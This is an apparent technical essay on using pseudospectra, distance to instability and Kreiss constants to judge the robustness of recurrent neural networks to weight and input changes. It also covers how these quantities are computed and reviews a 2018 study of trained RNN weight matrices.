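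Networks without negative weights are an exception, because their linear margin can cover the whole nonlinear system. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, derive an exact formula of this kind for certain control systems that contain a neural network. A similar argument works for the running example. Each Jacobian is W + E times slopes between 0 and 1, so no entry of a product of k Jacobians can exceed the same entry of (W + |E|)ᵏ in absolute value, where |E| contains the absolute values of the entries of E. These powers decay whenever E has norm below 0.0248, so a tanh or ReLU network built on W is stable for every input sequence under almost the full linear margin of 0.0249. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, which makes the argument much weaker.

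### Disturbances to the state

In a linear network, the resolvent also describes the response to an oscillating disturbance. Suppose a disturbance d_t is added to the state at every step, so that x_{t+1} = Wx_t + d_t. If d_t = zᵗd for some z on the unit circle, a stable network settles into an oscillation of the same frequency, x_t = zᵗ(zI − W)⁻¹d. The norm of the resolvent at z is therefore the largest possible gain at that frequency. The disturbance is constant when z = 1 and changes sign at every step when z = −1.

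In the running example the gain is about 40 at z = 1 and 4.5 at z = −1. A constant push of 0.01 on unit 2 eventually shifts unit 1 by 0.4. For 0.5 times the identity, which has the same eigenvalues, the gain at z = 1 is only 2.

The largest gain on the circle is 1 divided by the distance to instability. A network that starts from rest can't amplify any sequence of disturbances by more than this factor, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its summed squares. In control theory, this largest gain is called the H∞ norm. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) therefore treats finding the distance to instability as a special case of computing an H∞ norm. So the distance to instability determines both how small a weight change can destabilize a linear network and how strongly the network can amplify a persistent disturbance.

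Noise that is independent from step to step contains all frequencies equally, so its effect depends on an average over the circle. If each unit of the running example receives noise of standard deviation 1, the activity of unit 1 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 17. With 0.5 times the identity as the weight matrix, it is 1.15. Qian and Pehlevan were referring to this kind of noise when they wrote about robustness.

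Noise in the input, by contrast, has to pass through W_in. If the input of the running example reaches only unit 1, the gain from input to state is 2, since nothing excites unit 2. If the input reaches only unit 2, the gain is 40. W and its pseudospectrum are the same in both cases. The output weights matter too, so the correct quantity for a linear network is the norm of W_out(zI − W)⁻¹W_in, where W_out maps the state to the output.

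### Renumbering and rescaling hidden units

Renumbering a network's hidden units does not change what it computes, so a useful measure of robustness should not depend on their order.

The eigenvalues and pseudospectrum of a feedforward layer's weight matrix can change even when the network's function does not. For example, a layer with two inputs and two hidden units might have the weight matrix diag(1, 0), with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). This matrix is normal and has eigenvalues 1 and 0. Swapping the two hidden units swaps its rows, and swapping the columns of the next layer's matrix to match keeps the network's function the same. The first matrix now has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it is non-normal and both its eigenvalues are 0. For ε = 0.01, its pseudospectrum changes from two discs of radius 0.01 to one disc of radius about 0.1.

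Reordering the hidden units leaves the singular values at 1 and 0, because they depend on the length of the output relative to the input and not on any pairing of hidden unit 1 with input 1. Eigenvalues do depend on that pairing, since an eigenvector is a vector that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself. A feedforward layer has no natural pairing between its inputs and outputs, even if its matrix is square, so its pseudospectrum is meaningless as a measure of robustness.

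In a recurrent network the outputs of W are its next inputs, so renumbering the units permutes the rows and columns of W in the same way. The new matrix is PWPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. It has the same pseudospectra as W because P preserves lengths.

Rescaling is more troublesome. ReLU satisfies σ(cx) = cσ(x) for any c > 0, so one can multiply a hidden unit's activity by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) works out all such changes for recurrent networks. For a network with one hidden layer, the change replaces W by DWD⁻¹, W_in by DW_in, the bias b by Db and W_out by W_outD⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. The output for every input sequence and the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix stay the same, but the pseudospectrum generally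 changes.

For the running example and D = diag(1, 100), the entry of 10 becomes 0.1 and the other entries stay as they are. The effect is large:

| | W | DWD⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Radius of the 0.1-pseudospectrum around 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.141 |
| Distance to instability | 0.0249 | 0.452 |
| Largest norm of any power | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Two networks that compute the same function can thus differ by a factor of 18 in their distance to instability. The problem is worse for a linear network, because any invertible matrix can replace D. If W has a full set of eigenvectors, a suitable choice of coordinates makes the recurrent matrix diagonal and therefore normal.

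A good defense of the pseudospectrum is that noise acts on the numbers a chip stores, not on the function they compute. If the chip adds errors of a fixed absolute size to each weight, a network stored as DWD⁻¹ is further from instability than one stored as W. The stored weights also matter for training. According to *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), rescaling a unit in a feedforward ReLU network leaves the output unchanged but alters the relative learning speeds of its incoming and outgoing weights.

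I think this reply works for stability but not for robustness as a whole, because rescaling shifts some of the fragility elsewhere. An error of 0.001 in the entry of 10 changes the signal from unit 2 to unit 1 by 0.01%. In the rescaled network that entry is 0.1, so the same error changes the signal by 1%. The output weights of unit 2 are also 100 times smaller, so noise swamps them more easily. The pseudospectrum reflects the improvement in the eigenvalues but not these losses.

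The reply also depends on the noise having a fixed absolute size. Floating-point rounding makes errors roughly proportional to each weight, and changing an entry of W by 1% changes the same entry of DWD⁻¹ by 1%. Rescaling therefore doesn't affect which eigenvalues such errors can produce. In the running example, proportional errors leave the zero weight at zero, and the network becomes unstable only if a diagonal weight doubles. Control theorists use the structured singular value to measure the effect of restricted changes. Noferini and Poloni show that it stays the same under rescalings that commute with the permitted changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but good bounds are often available.

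For tanh networks the problem mostly disappears, since tanh(100x) is not 100 tanh(x). One can still flip the sign of a unit, but sign flips preserve lengths and do not change the pseudospectrum.

### Changing Jacobians

Away from a fixed point, a small disturbance evolves under a product of changing Jacobians, much as the training gradient does. Neither the eigenvalues nor the pseudospectrum of W determines how such a product grows.

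A two-unit ReLU network can amplify a disturbance even when its recurrent matrix and each of its Jacobians are stable on their own. Suppose the recurrent matrix has rows (0.9, 1.5) and (−1, −0.9), which give eigenvalues ±0.83i. The Jacobian has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0 when only unit 1 is active, and −0.9 and 0 when only unit 2 is active. If the inputs activate one unit at a time, alternating and starting with unit 1, a disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0.9, −1), then (−1.5, 0.9), then (−1.35, 1.5), then (2.25, −1.35). Its first entry grows by a factor of 1.5 in absolute value every two steps, until the disturbance is large enough to change which units are active.

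This can't happen if W is normal with a spectral radius below 1, because its spectral norm is then also below 1, which makes the network stable in Miller and Hardt's strict sense. Non-normality therefore matters for the nonlinear network mainly because the eigenvalues alone no longer show whether the network is stable.

The standard measure for such products is the Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink along a trajectory. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual calculation. At each step, one applies the Jacobian to a set of perpendicular disturbances, makes them perpendicular again, and records how much each has stretched. The average over many steps gives the exponents, and repeating the calculation for different input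 sequences shows how much the exponents depend on the input.

Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, derives all the exponents for a large random tanh network, a problem that had been open for nearly four decades. When the network's zero state is stable, the exponents follow from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, but in the chaotic regime they require the full nonlinear dynamics. Clark also points out that smooth changes of coordinates leave Lyapunov exponents unchanged, which is not true of pseudospectra. W and DWD⁻¹ from the running example therefore both have exponents of log 0.5, which don't reflect the tenfold transient growth in W or its small margin against weight changes.

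There is some evidence that single Jacobians are more informative than the two-unit example suggests. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) reports that the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues approximate the network's Lyapunov exponents fairly well when the Jacobian is evaluated at states the network visits. But those networks are random, and training may coordinate weights and inputs in a way that breaks the approximation. The result also concerns the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, not those of the weight matrix.

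### Gated networks

In LSTM and GRU networks, no single weight matrix carries the state forward. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, has an update gate z that decides how much of the old state h to keep, and a reset gate r that decides how much of the old state to use in computing new content. Both are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and each has its own recurrent matrix. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give the state Jacobian:

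J = ẑ + (I − ẑ)φ̂′U_h(r̂ + ĥr̂′U_r) + (ĥ − φ̂)ẑ′U_z

A hat over a vector denotes the diagonal matrix with that vector on its diagonal, φ is the tanh of the candidate content, primes denote derivatives, and h is the previous state. U_h, U_r and U_z are the recurrent matrices for the candidate content, the reset gate and the update gate.

At the zero state, with no input and all biases zero, both gates equal 0.5 and the Jacobian J reduces to 0.5I + 0.25U_h. Each eigenvalue λ of U_h gives J an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 0.25λ, so any real λ between −6 and 2 is stable. Checking the eigenvalues of U_h against the unit circle would therefore wrongly flag an eigenvalue of 1.5 as unstable. The gate matrices U_r and U_z drop out, so their pseudospectra give no information about stability at the zero state. At other states these matrices do contribute, but the network never applies either one repeatedly by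 itself.

An LSTM has four recurrent matrices. It also has two state vectors, the cell and the hidden state, so its Jacobian has four blocks, which *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) gives in full. For a gated network, it makes sense to plot the pseudospectrum of this whole Jacobian at a chosen state. The plot shows the effect of arbitrary changes to the Jacobian. Translating these into changes to the weights takes further work, because one weight can affect several blocks and the gates scale its effect.

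### Real, sparse and random changes

Besides complex entries, the standard pseudospectrum allows other perturbations E that actual faults do not produce. Pruned connections may not exist in the hardware, and rounding changes each weight by a limited amount. A real pseudospectrum admits only real E, while a structured pseudospectrum admits only E that follow some pattern, such as having zeros wherever W does.

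*Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (2017) gives an example of how much it can matter whether changes are restricted to real numbers. The matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and only the lower left entry may change. If the change is real and smaller than 1 in absolute value, the eigenvalues stay on the imaginary axis. A complex change would move them off it, so an unrestricted plot would show regions that the eigenvalues can't reach under real changes.

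Holding some entries fixed can have an even larger effect. Katewa and Pasqualetti mention a triangular 2 × 2 matrix in which only the upper right entry may change. The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so no change to that entry makes the matrix unstable, and the structured distance to instability is infinite. In the running example, if the zero is a missing connection that no fault can create, W stays triangular and the distance rises from 0.0249 to 0.5, the same as for a normal matrix with these eigenvalues. The smaller distance depended on allowing that zero to change.

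This is a serious problem for sparse networks, though not for dense ones, where training leaves hardly any weight at exactly zero. Structured distances are also harder to compute, because the smallest singular value no longer gives them. Methods such as the one in *Rank-1 matrix differential equations for structured eigenvalue optimization* (2022) instead search step by step for the worst permitted change.

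Even among permitted changes, the worst one may be very unlikely. Let v and y be unit right and left eigenvectors of a simple eigenvalue. A small change E moves the eigenvalue by about y*Ev/(y*v), so the largest possible shift is about κ‖E‖, where κ = 1/|y*v|. Embree and Carden call κ the condition number of the eigenvalue.

If the entries of E are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, then y*Ev also has standard deviation s, and the eigenvalue typically moves by about κs. For an n × n matrix, ‖E‖ is about 2s√n, so the worst change of the same norm would move the eigenvalue by 2κs√n, which is 63 times the typical shift for 1,000 units. Non-normality still magnifies random noise through κ, but the pseudospectrum greatly overstates the effect of a random fault of a given norm. These estimates of the shift hold only for small changes and simple eigenvalues, and in a large network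 some eigenvalues will move further than the typical one.

Rounding produces a similar gap in the norm of the error itself. If each weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is rounded to the nearest multiple of q, the norm of the error could be as large as 500q. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, the norm is about 18q.

The sign of a change can matter too. In the running example, raising the lower left entry by 0.025 moves an eigenvalue onto the unit circle, but lowering it produces a complex pair of eigenvalues that reaches the circle only when the entry has dropped by 0.075. Worst-case analysis is right for an attacker who can choose the weights, but for a chip with random faults I'd rather sample the faults and measure their effects, as some of the experiments on changed weights do.

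### From eigenvalues to outputs

An eigenvalue that crosses the unit circle may not change anything a user would notice. Its unit might have no path to the output. The sequence might be short, so that an eigenvalue of 1.001, for example, amplifies a disturbance by only about 10% over 100 steps. The nonlinearity may also limit the growth. In a single tanh unit with x_t = w tanh(x_{t−1}), raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 makes the zero state unstable, but the unit then settles near 0.17 or −0.17. Whether that flips a classifier's decision depends on the output weights and on how close the decision was.

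Changing the output weights can ruin a network without moving any eigenvalue of W. In the Mamba experiments of Feng and colleagues, noise on the output projection was among the most damaging kinds.

For a change to a single input, the relevant object is the input–output Jacobian. Let J_t be the Jacobian that takes the state at step t − 1 to the state at step t, and let the output at step T be W_out x_T. To first order, a change Δu at step k alters this output by

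W_out J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} W_in Δu

The spectral norm of the matrix in front of Δu is the largest first-order effect per unit of input change. It depends on the input sequence because the slopes do. Doubling W_in doubles the norm unless the slopes change too. In a linear version of the running example, with the input going only to unit 2 and the output taken only from unit 1, a change made one or two steps before the end has a gain of 10, compared with 0.0004 for a change made twenty steps before the end. An adversary would therefore concentrate on the last few inputs, a strategy that is hard to guess from a plot in the complex plane.

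To first order, a small weight change E adds a disturbance Eσ(x_{k−1}) to the state at every step k. The same products of Jacobians that carry an input disturbance W_in Δu to the output also carry this one, and the effects from all the steps add up. This connects weight robustness to input robustness, since both can suffer if the products are large. But a weight change acts throughout the sequence and in directions that the input may be unable to reach, so a network can be robust to one kind of change without being robust to the other.

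The table lists what one can infer from a pseudospectrum and what each inference requires.

| Inference | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No recurrent weight change below a given norm causes instability | A linear network, or the zero state of a tanh network without input or bias |
| The same for another fixed point | The Jacobian at that point instead of W, and a bound on how far the slopes change |
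| The same for all states and inputs | A further argument, such as non-negative weights or a spectral norm safely below 1 |
| Some weight change of a given norm causes instability | The conditions of the first row, and faults that can produce that particular change |
| Random faults of that norm are likely to cause instability | A model of the faults; the pseudospectrum is not enough |
| Persistent disturbances to the state grow by up to a given factor | A linear network, or small disturbances near a stable fixed point |
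| Small input changes have a large effect on the output | W_in, W_out and the Jacobians along the input sequence |
| One ReLU network is more robust than another | Weights as stored, noise of the same absolute size, and a check of the input and output weights |
| A gated network is stable near a given state | The full state Jacobian, not the matrix of one gate |
| A feedforward layer is robust | Nothing makes this inference valid; singular values are the place to start |

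## How pseudospectra are computed

A formula gave the pseudospectrum for the 2 × 2 examples. A trained weight matrix usually has hundreds of rows and no such formula, so a computer has to find the smallest singular value of zI − W numerically at many points z.

### The grid method

The basic method follows directly from the definition:

1. Choose a rectangle in the complex plane and cover it with a grid of points z.
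2. At each point, compute the singular values of zI − W and keep the smallest.
3. Choose a value of ε and draw the contour where the smallest singular value equals ε. The region where it is below ε is the ε-pseudospectrum.

Step 2 doesn't involve ε, so the same grid can be used to draw any number of contours. The standard plots in *Pseudospectra Introduction* show three, at ε = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. To assess stability, the rectangle has to include the unit circle. For a real matrix, the plot is symmetric about the real axis, so half the grid is enough.

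A full singular value decomposition takes on the order of n³ operations. For n = 128, that is about 2.1 million operations per grid point, or 21 billion for a 100 × 100 grid, times a constant that depends on the routine. In *Neural-Guided Domain Restriction to Accelerate Pseudospectra Computation for Structured Non-normal Banded Matrices* (Punia, Kumar and Lal, 2026), this grid calculation took an average of 3.73 seconds for 64 × 64 matrices on a single processor thread. If the time grows as n³, it would take about 30 seconds for a 128-unit network and more than four hours for a 1,024-unit network.

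One can also trace a contour directly. The singular vectors at a point give the derivatives of the smallest singular value, which give the contour's direction. This takes far fewer points, but each ε needs its own run. Embree and Carden also warn about cusps, holes and disconnected pieces. Tracing one closed curve doesn't show whether there are others.

### Reusing one factorization

The standard way to speed up the computation is to factor W once, since only z changes from one grid point to the next. Any square matrix has a Schur factorization W = UTU*, where U preserves lengths and T is upper triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. Then zI − W = U(zI − T)U*, so zI − T has the same singular values as zI − W. Computing T takes order n³ operations.

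At each grid point, the program then computes only the smallest singular value s of zI − T, using inverse iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by (zI − T)⁻¹ and then by the conjugate transpose of that inverse, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The factor by which the vector grows in each round approaches 1/s². The program solves two triangular systems per round, one unknown at a time, instead of forming the inverse, which takes order n² operations per round. Inverse Lanczos iteration needs fewer rounds because it combines the vectors from all rounds so far. Embree and Carden report that the number of rounds per point stays roughly constant.

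The iteration converges quickly when s is much smaller than the next singular value, as is often the case for strongly non-normal matrices. In the running example, where W has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), the two singular values at z = 1 are 0.0249 and 10.02, and one or two rounds are enough. The iteration can take much longer when the smallest singular values are close together. *Resistive tearing* (2024), a thesis on plasma instabilities, calls the method fast but less robust than a full decomposition.

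Together, such techniques speed up the computation by a factor of about n/4 for matrices with fewer than 1,000 rows, according to Trefethen's 1999 paper, as reported in the University of Oxford's *A Brief Survey of Computational Methods*. For 128 units that would be a factor of 32, which would cut the 30 seconds to about one. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, used the Schur method for roughly 350,000 analyses of transformer attention matrices, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle at this size.

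### Large and low-rank matrices

For much larger matrices, even one Schur factorization is impractical. A dense matrix with 100,000 rows takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision, and a sparse matrix loses its zeros in the factorization. The usual remedy is projection, which means computing the pseudospectrum of the k × k matrix V*WV instead, where V has k orthonormal columns and k is much smaller than n. These columns can span the eigenvectors for the eigenvalues of interest, or the vectors x, Wx, W²x and so on for some starting vector x. By 2000, researchers had used projection to compute pseudospectra of matrices with hundreds of thousands of rows, according to the Oxford survey.

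Projecting onto eigenvectors can make the pseudospectrum look smaller but never larger, because it minimizes the length of (zI − W)v over only some of the unit vectors v. The same is true of the second choice of V if we keep an extra row of the projected matrix. So W is fragile if a projected contour crosses the unit circle, but it may still be fragile if the contour stays inside. In the running example, the only eigenvector is (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives the 1 × 1 matrix 0.5, whose distance to instability is 0.5, twenty times the true value.

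Newer methods build the subspace more carefully. *Large-Scale Minimization of the Pseudospectral Abscissa* (Aliyev and Mengi, 2022) adds one singular vector at a time, taken at the point of the pseudospectrum that currently matters most, and handles matrices with thousands of rows. *Uniform Approximation of Eigenproblems of a Large-Scale Parameter-Dependent Hermitian Matrix* (2024) starts from eigenvectors and builds subspaces that work across a whole region of the plane.

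Matrices in machine learning are often dense but close to low rank. If W has rank r, it is a product AB* of two n × r matrices. Kostić, Cvetković and Cvetković (2026), in *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems*, prove that the smallest singular value of zI − W is then exactly the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of a certain 2r × 2r matrix. For 1,000 units and rank 20, each grid point requires the eigenvalues of a 40 × 40 matrix. They caution that the small matrix may be non-normal, which makes its computed eigenvalues unreliable, and give a second form of the problem that avoids this.

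The r × r core matrix B*A has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W, and people often use it as a stand-in, but its pseudospectra can be different. Li's counterexample is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which is the product of the column (1, 0) and the row (0, 1). Its core is the number 0, whose 0.01-pseudospectrum is a disc of radius 0.01, while the 0.01-pseudospectrum of the full matrix is a disc of radius about 0.1. They differ because the core contains the overlaps between the columns of A and those of B, but not the lengths and angles that determine singular values.

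When W is only approximately low-rank, one can drop its small singular values. If the largest one dropped is σ, the true ε-pseudospectrum lies between the truncated matrix's pseudospectra for ε − σ and ε + σ. These bounds are useful only if σ is well below the distance to instability. The running example has singular values 10.02 and 0.0249. Dropping the second, though it is far smaller, changes the eigenvalues from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9975 and 0. Kostić and colleagues quote a similar bound for the Kreiss constant. It guarantees an error of at most 10% only if σ is no more than an eleventh of the distance to instability.

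### Finding single numbers without a plot

The distance to instability is the minimum of the smallest singular value of zI − W over the unit circle. Computing it doesn't require plotting the pseudospectra over the complex plane, and one method can search the whole circle at once.

If ε is a singular value of zI − W, there are unit vectors u and v with (zI − W)v = εu and (zI − W)*u = εv. On the unit circle, z = e^{iθ}. Multiplying the second equation by e^{iθ} makes both linear in e^{iθ}, so together they form an eigenvalue problem of size 2n. Solving it gives every angle θ at which some singular value of e^{iθ}I − W equals ε.

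In the running example, a first guess of ε = 0.1 gives two crossings, at about 76° above and below the real axis. The smallest singular value is below 0.1 between them and is 0.0249 at the midpoint, z = 1. Repeating the test with a value just under 0.0249 gives no crossings, which proves that 0.0249 is the minimum. Kostić and colleagues trace this kind of search to Ralph Byers, who introduced it to compute the distance to instability.

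A cruder method, often accurate enough, is to compute the smallest singular value of zI − W at 1,000 evenly spaced points z on the unit circle, which takes a tenth of the work of a 100 × 100 grid. Every point on the circle is within 0.0032 of one of these points, and moving z by a distance d changes each singular value by at most d. The smallest value found therefore exceeds the true distance from W to the nearest matrix with an eigenvalue on the circle by at most 0.0032.

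The criss-cross algorithm of Burke, Lewis and Overton finds the pseudospectral abscissa, the largest real part in the ε-pseudospectrum. The version for the pseudospectral radius finds the arcs of a circle that lie inside the pseudospectrum, then searches outward along a ray through the middle of each arc for the last boundary point. It draws the next circle through the farthest point found and repeats until no arc is left. The radius of the final circle is the pseudospectral radius. Aliyev and Mengi describe the abscissa version as reliable and quadratically convergent, so near the end each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Benner and Mitchell (2017), in *Extended and improved criss-cross algorithms for computing the spectral value set abscissa*, reduced the number of time-consuming eigenvalue problems and fixed a difficulty with the radius version.

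The Kreiss constant is harder to compute because it requires a search over the whole region outside the unit circle. Any point z there gives a lower bound, (|z| − 1)‖(zI − W)⁻¹‖, and ordinary optimization from a few starting points quickly improves it. But a local maximum can be far below the true value, so it is hard to know when to stop. Until 2019, people plotted (ρ_ε(W) − 1)/ε against ε and read off the peak. Mitchell then gave the first algorithms guaranteed to find the true value, but they took order n⁶ operations. A faster variant took order n⁴ on average but appeared less reliable.

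Mitchell (2019), in *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants*, reduced the work of computing a Kreiss constant to order kn³, where k is the number of angles at which the algorithm evaluates a test function, typically thousands. For a 100 × 100 matrix from fluid mechanics, the new method took 150 seconds, while a single step of an older method took 47 hours. For the stable version of the 55 × 55 Boeing flutter model, the new method took 6 seconds and found a Kreiss constant of about 36,000, which means that some disturbance of that system grows by at least that factor before it decays.

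Both of those are continuous-time problems, but recurrent networks run in discrete time, where the calculation is slower. A random 100 × 100 matrix took 20 minutes on one core. At the same k, a 1,000-unit network would take two weeks, so a lower bound from local optimization is the realistic option for networks of that size. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (Apkarian and Noll, 2019) gives another exact method for continuous time, which computes the constant as the largest H∞ norm in a one-parameter family of systems.

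### Software and recent speed-ups

The standard program is EigTool, which Thomas Wright wrote in MATLAB at Oxford in 2002. It handles dense and sparse matrices and also computes the pseudospectral abscissa and radius. Trefethen lists Mark Embree as its maintainer. Pseudospectra.jl is largely a translation of EigTool into Julia, and PseudoPy is a Python version. Python is probably the easiest choice for a network trained in a Python framework, since the weights are already available there as an array.

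Punia and colleagues used a neural network to speed up the grid method. Their classifier, which has about 45,000 parameters, takes as input 30 features of the matrix, such as its eigenvalue spread and condition number, and the position of each grid point relative to the eigenvalues. It predicts which points lie in the 0.01-pseudospectrum, and the program computes singular values only at those points. On 50 test matrices, the method evaluated about 16% of the grid and found 99.5% of the points in the pseudospectrum. It ran 2.45 times as fast as the full grid, taking 1.57 seconds instead of 3.73.

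This is a modest gain, because the comparison is with a full decomposition at every point. By the n/4 rule, the Schur method should be about 16 times as fast for 64 × 64 matrices and finish in roughly a quarter of a second, while the classifier alone takes 0.38 seconds. The classifier might be worth using for larger matrices, but Punia and colleagues trained and tested it only on 64 × 64 banded matrices, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 near the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Trained recurrent matrices are usually dense. The classifier's errors are also dangerous, because missing a sensitive point makes the matrix look more robust than it is.

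### Choices that can change the verdict

Two people can analyze the same matrix correctly and disagree about whether it is robust, probably most often because they chose ε differently. A change of norm 0.01 is large for a matrix of norm 0.1 but tiny for one of norm 10, so some people measure ε relative to ‖W‖. PortraitMatlab, a package in the Oxford survey's list, does this automatically. In the running example, ‖W‖ is about 10, so "ε = 0.01" means a change of 0.01 under the usual definition and 0.1 in PortraitMatlab. Under the usual definition, the contour is a circle of radius 0.32 around 0.5, which lies inside the unit circle. In PortraitMatlab, the radius is 1.005 and the contour crosses the unit circle.

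Either convention is acceptable, but ε should match the size of the expected error. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight of a 128-unit network changes the weight matrix by about 0.23 in norm, so the contour for ε = 0.01 is far too small to cover it. A relative ε makes more sense for rounding errors, which are proportional to each weight.

Floating-point precision limits how small ε can be. Standard routines return singular values with an error of roughly ‖W‖ times the machine precision, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 10⁻⁷ in single. For a matrix of norm 10 in single precision, contours below about 10⁻⁶ show only rounding error. Networks often store their weights in single precision or lower, so one should convert them to double before starting. Even double precision can be insufficient for some matrices, such as Embree and Carden's 11 × 11 integer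 matrix with eigenvalues −1, −2, …, −11 and a norm of 5 × 10⁸. Rounding changes this matrix by about 10⁻⁷, and the computed eigenvalues can lie anywhere in the corresponding pseudospectrum. A mathematical proof has to bound these errors explicitly, including those in the Schur factorization, as *A pseudospectral approach to rigorous numerical estimation of resonances of transfer operators* (2025) does.

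Grids can miss small discs. A grid with 100 points per side on the square from −1.5 to 1.5 has a spacing of 0.03, and because 100 is even, the nearest rows lie 0.015 above and below the real axis. Suppose W is normal with an eigenvalue at 0.995. Its 0.01-pseudospectrum includes a disc that reaches 1.005, outside the unit circle, but no grid point falls inside that disc, so the plot shows no contour there. The reported pseudospectral radius could then be smaller than the spectral radius. To prevent this, Li never reports less than the spectral radius plus ε, which is always a valid lower bound. Adding grid points around each eigenvalue also works.

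Switching from the spectral to the Frobenius norm for E doesn't change the pseudospectra, because the smallest change that creates a given eigenvalue can have rank one, and the two norms agree on rank-one matrices. Changing the norm used to measure the state, however, can change the pseudospectra greatly, as rescaling the hidden units did. Kostić and colleagues show this with transfer operators, which map a function of a random system's state to its expected value one step later. In the norm natural to these operators, the Kreiss constant is always 1, even when the underlying process is highly non-normal, but it need not be 1 in the norm of the function space used to learn the operator. They therefore test a learned model by computing its constant in the natural norm, which was much larger than 1 when the rank or regularization was badly chosen.

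### Checking a program against known answers

A Jordan block is a good test case for a program that computes the pseudospectral radius, because it is extremely non-normal and its radius is easy to estimate. The 10 × 10 block has ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 0. Putting δ in the lower left corner changes the characteristic equation from λ¹⁰ = 0 to λ¹⁰ = δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, every eigenvalue has absolute value 10⁻⁰·⁶, or 0.251. The best change of the same norm moves an eigenvalue slightly farther from 0, and Li's program gives a radius of 0.253. A program that returns a radius near 10⁻⁶ has probably treated the matrix as normal.

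Li also checked that normal matrices with a spectral radius below 1 gave a Kreiss constant of 1.0000, and that the fast method agreed with full decompositions to within one part in a million. The running example, which has a distance to instability of 0.0249 and a Kreiss constant of 5.05, can serve as another test.

A single point z on the ε contour is also easy to check. Embree and Carden's proof shows how to build the smallest rank-one change E that puts an eigenvalue of W + E at z. Up to rounding, E should have norm ε, and the computed eigenvalues of W + E should include z.

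Many people instead add random matrices of norm ε to W and plot the resulting eigenvalues as dots. Nicholas Higham's script ps.m, also in the Oxford survey's list, does this. The dots all lie in the pseudospectrum but usually fill only part of it, because a random change is rarely in the most damaging direction. For the Jordan block, random changes of norm 10⁻⁶ typically produce eigenvalues of absolute value about 0.2. This is close to the edge of the pseudospectrum because taking a tenth root greatly reduces the difference between the effects of random and worst-case changes.

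For a simple eigenvalue of a 1,000-unit network, the worst-case change is about 63 times the typical random change. Reaching the edge of the pseudospectrum by chance would take a draw about 63 standard deviations from the mean, which no feasible number of samples will produce. The outer edge of the cloud of sampled eigenvalues is therefore not an estimate of the pseudospectral radius.

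## The 2018 study of trained recurrent networks

Sengupta and Friston doubted the common assumption that a highly accurate recurrent network must also be stable. They also doubted that a stable network must be robust to small changes in its weights. To find out, they trained networks on three standard tasks and plotted the pseudospectra of the resulting weight matrices.

The 2018 study claims that training can produce unstable recurrent matrices even when accuracy is high. It also claims that trained recurrent matrices are often non-normal, which makes the networks fragile, and that forcing the eigenvalues into the unit disc makes a network stable but leaves it "highly nonrobust".

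### Networks, accuracies and plots

Sengupta and Friston trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on each task. In the addition task, a network receives two random numbers and has to output their sum. They used 45,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing, and the networks had two recurrent layers with 128 hidden units. The second task was to judge whether an IMDB movie review is positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews each for training and testing. Here the simple network had 16 units, and the LSTM and GRU had 32 each. (The paper describes these as numbers of "hidden layers", which is almost certainly a mistake for units.) The third task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. The network read each 28-by-28-pixel image one row at a time, in 28 steps. These networks had 100 units and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

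The networks did well on the first two tasks. On addition, the LSTM reached 99.87% and the GRU 99.94%, and the three types of network did not differ significantly. On the reviews, the LSTM reached 83.81% and the GRU 85.96%, and the simple network scored close to both.

On MNIST, the LSTM failed to converge from three different random starts, and the GRU reached only 19.37 to 22.47% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The learning rate was probably too low. Training for 200 epochs on 60,000 images in batches of 32 takes 375,000 updates. An optimizer that moves each weight by about the learning rate per update can therefore move a weight by at most about 0.4 in total. Starting from an identity matrix instead of random weights raised the accuracy above 92%. Sengupta and Friston had chosen random starts to keep the usual difficulty of training.

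The researchers then computed the Henrici number of each recurrent matrix. The table lists the values for the gated networks and for the simple network on addition. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices per layer and a GRU has three.

| Network | Henrici numbers |
|---|---|
| Addition, simple network, two layers | 1.6 and 2.3 |
| Addition, LSTM, first layer | 5, 3.6, 1.3, 4.5 |
| Addition, LSTM, second layer | 4, 3.5, 2.2, 4.2 |
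| Addition, GRU, first layer | 4.8, 4.2, 1.6 |
| Addition, GRU, second layer | 4, 3.1, 2.4 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.6, 3.8, 1.2, 2.4 |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.9, 1.8, 0.8 |
| MNIST, GRU | 4.7, 5.9, 6 |

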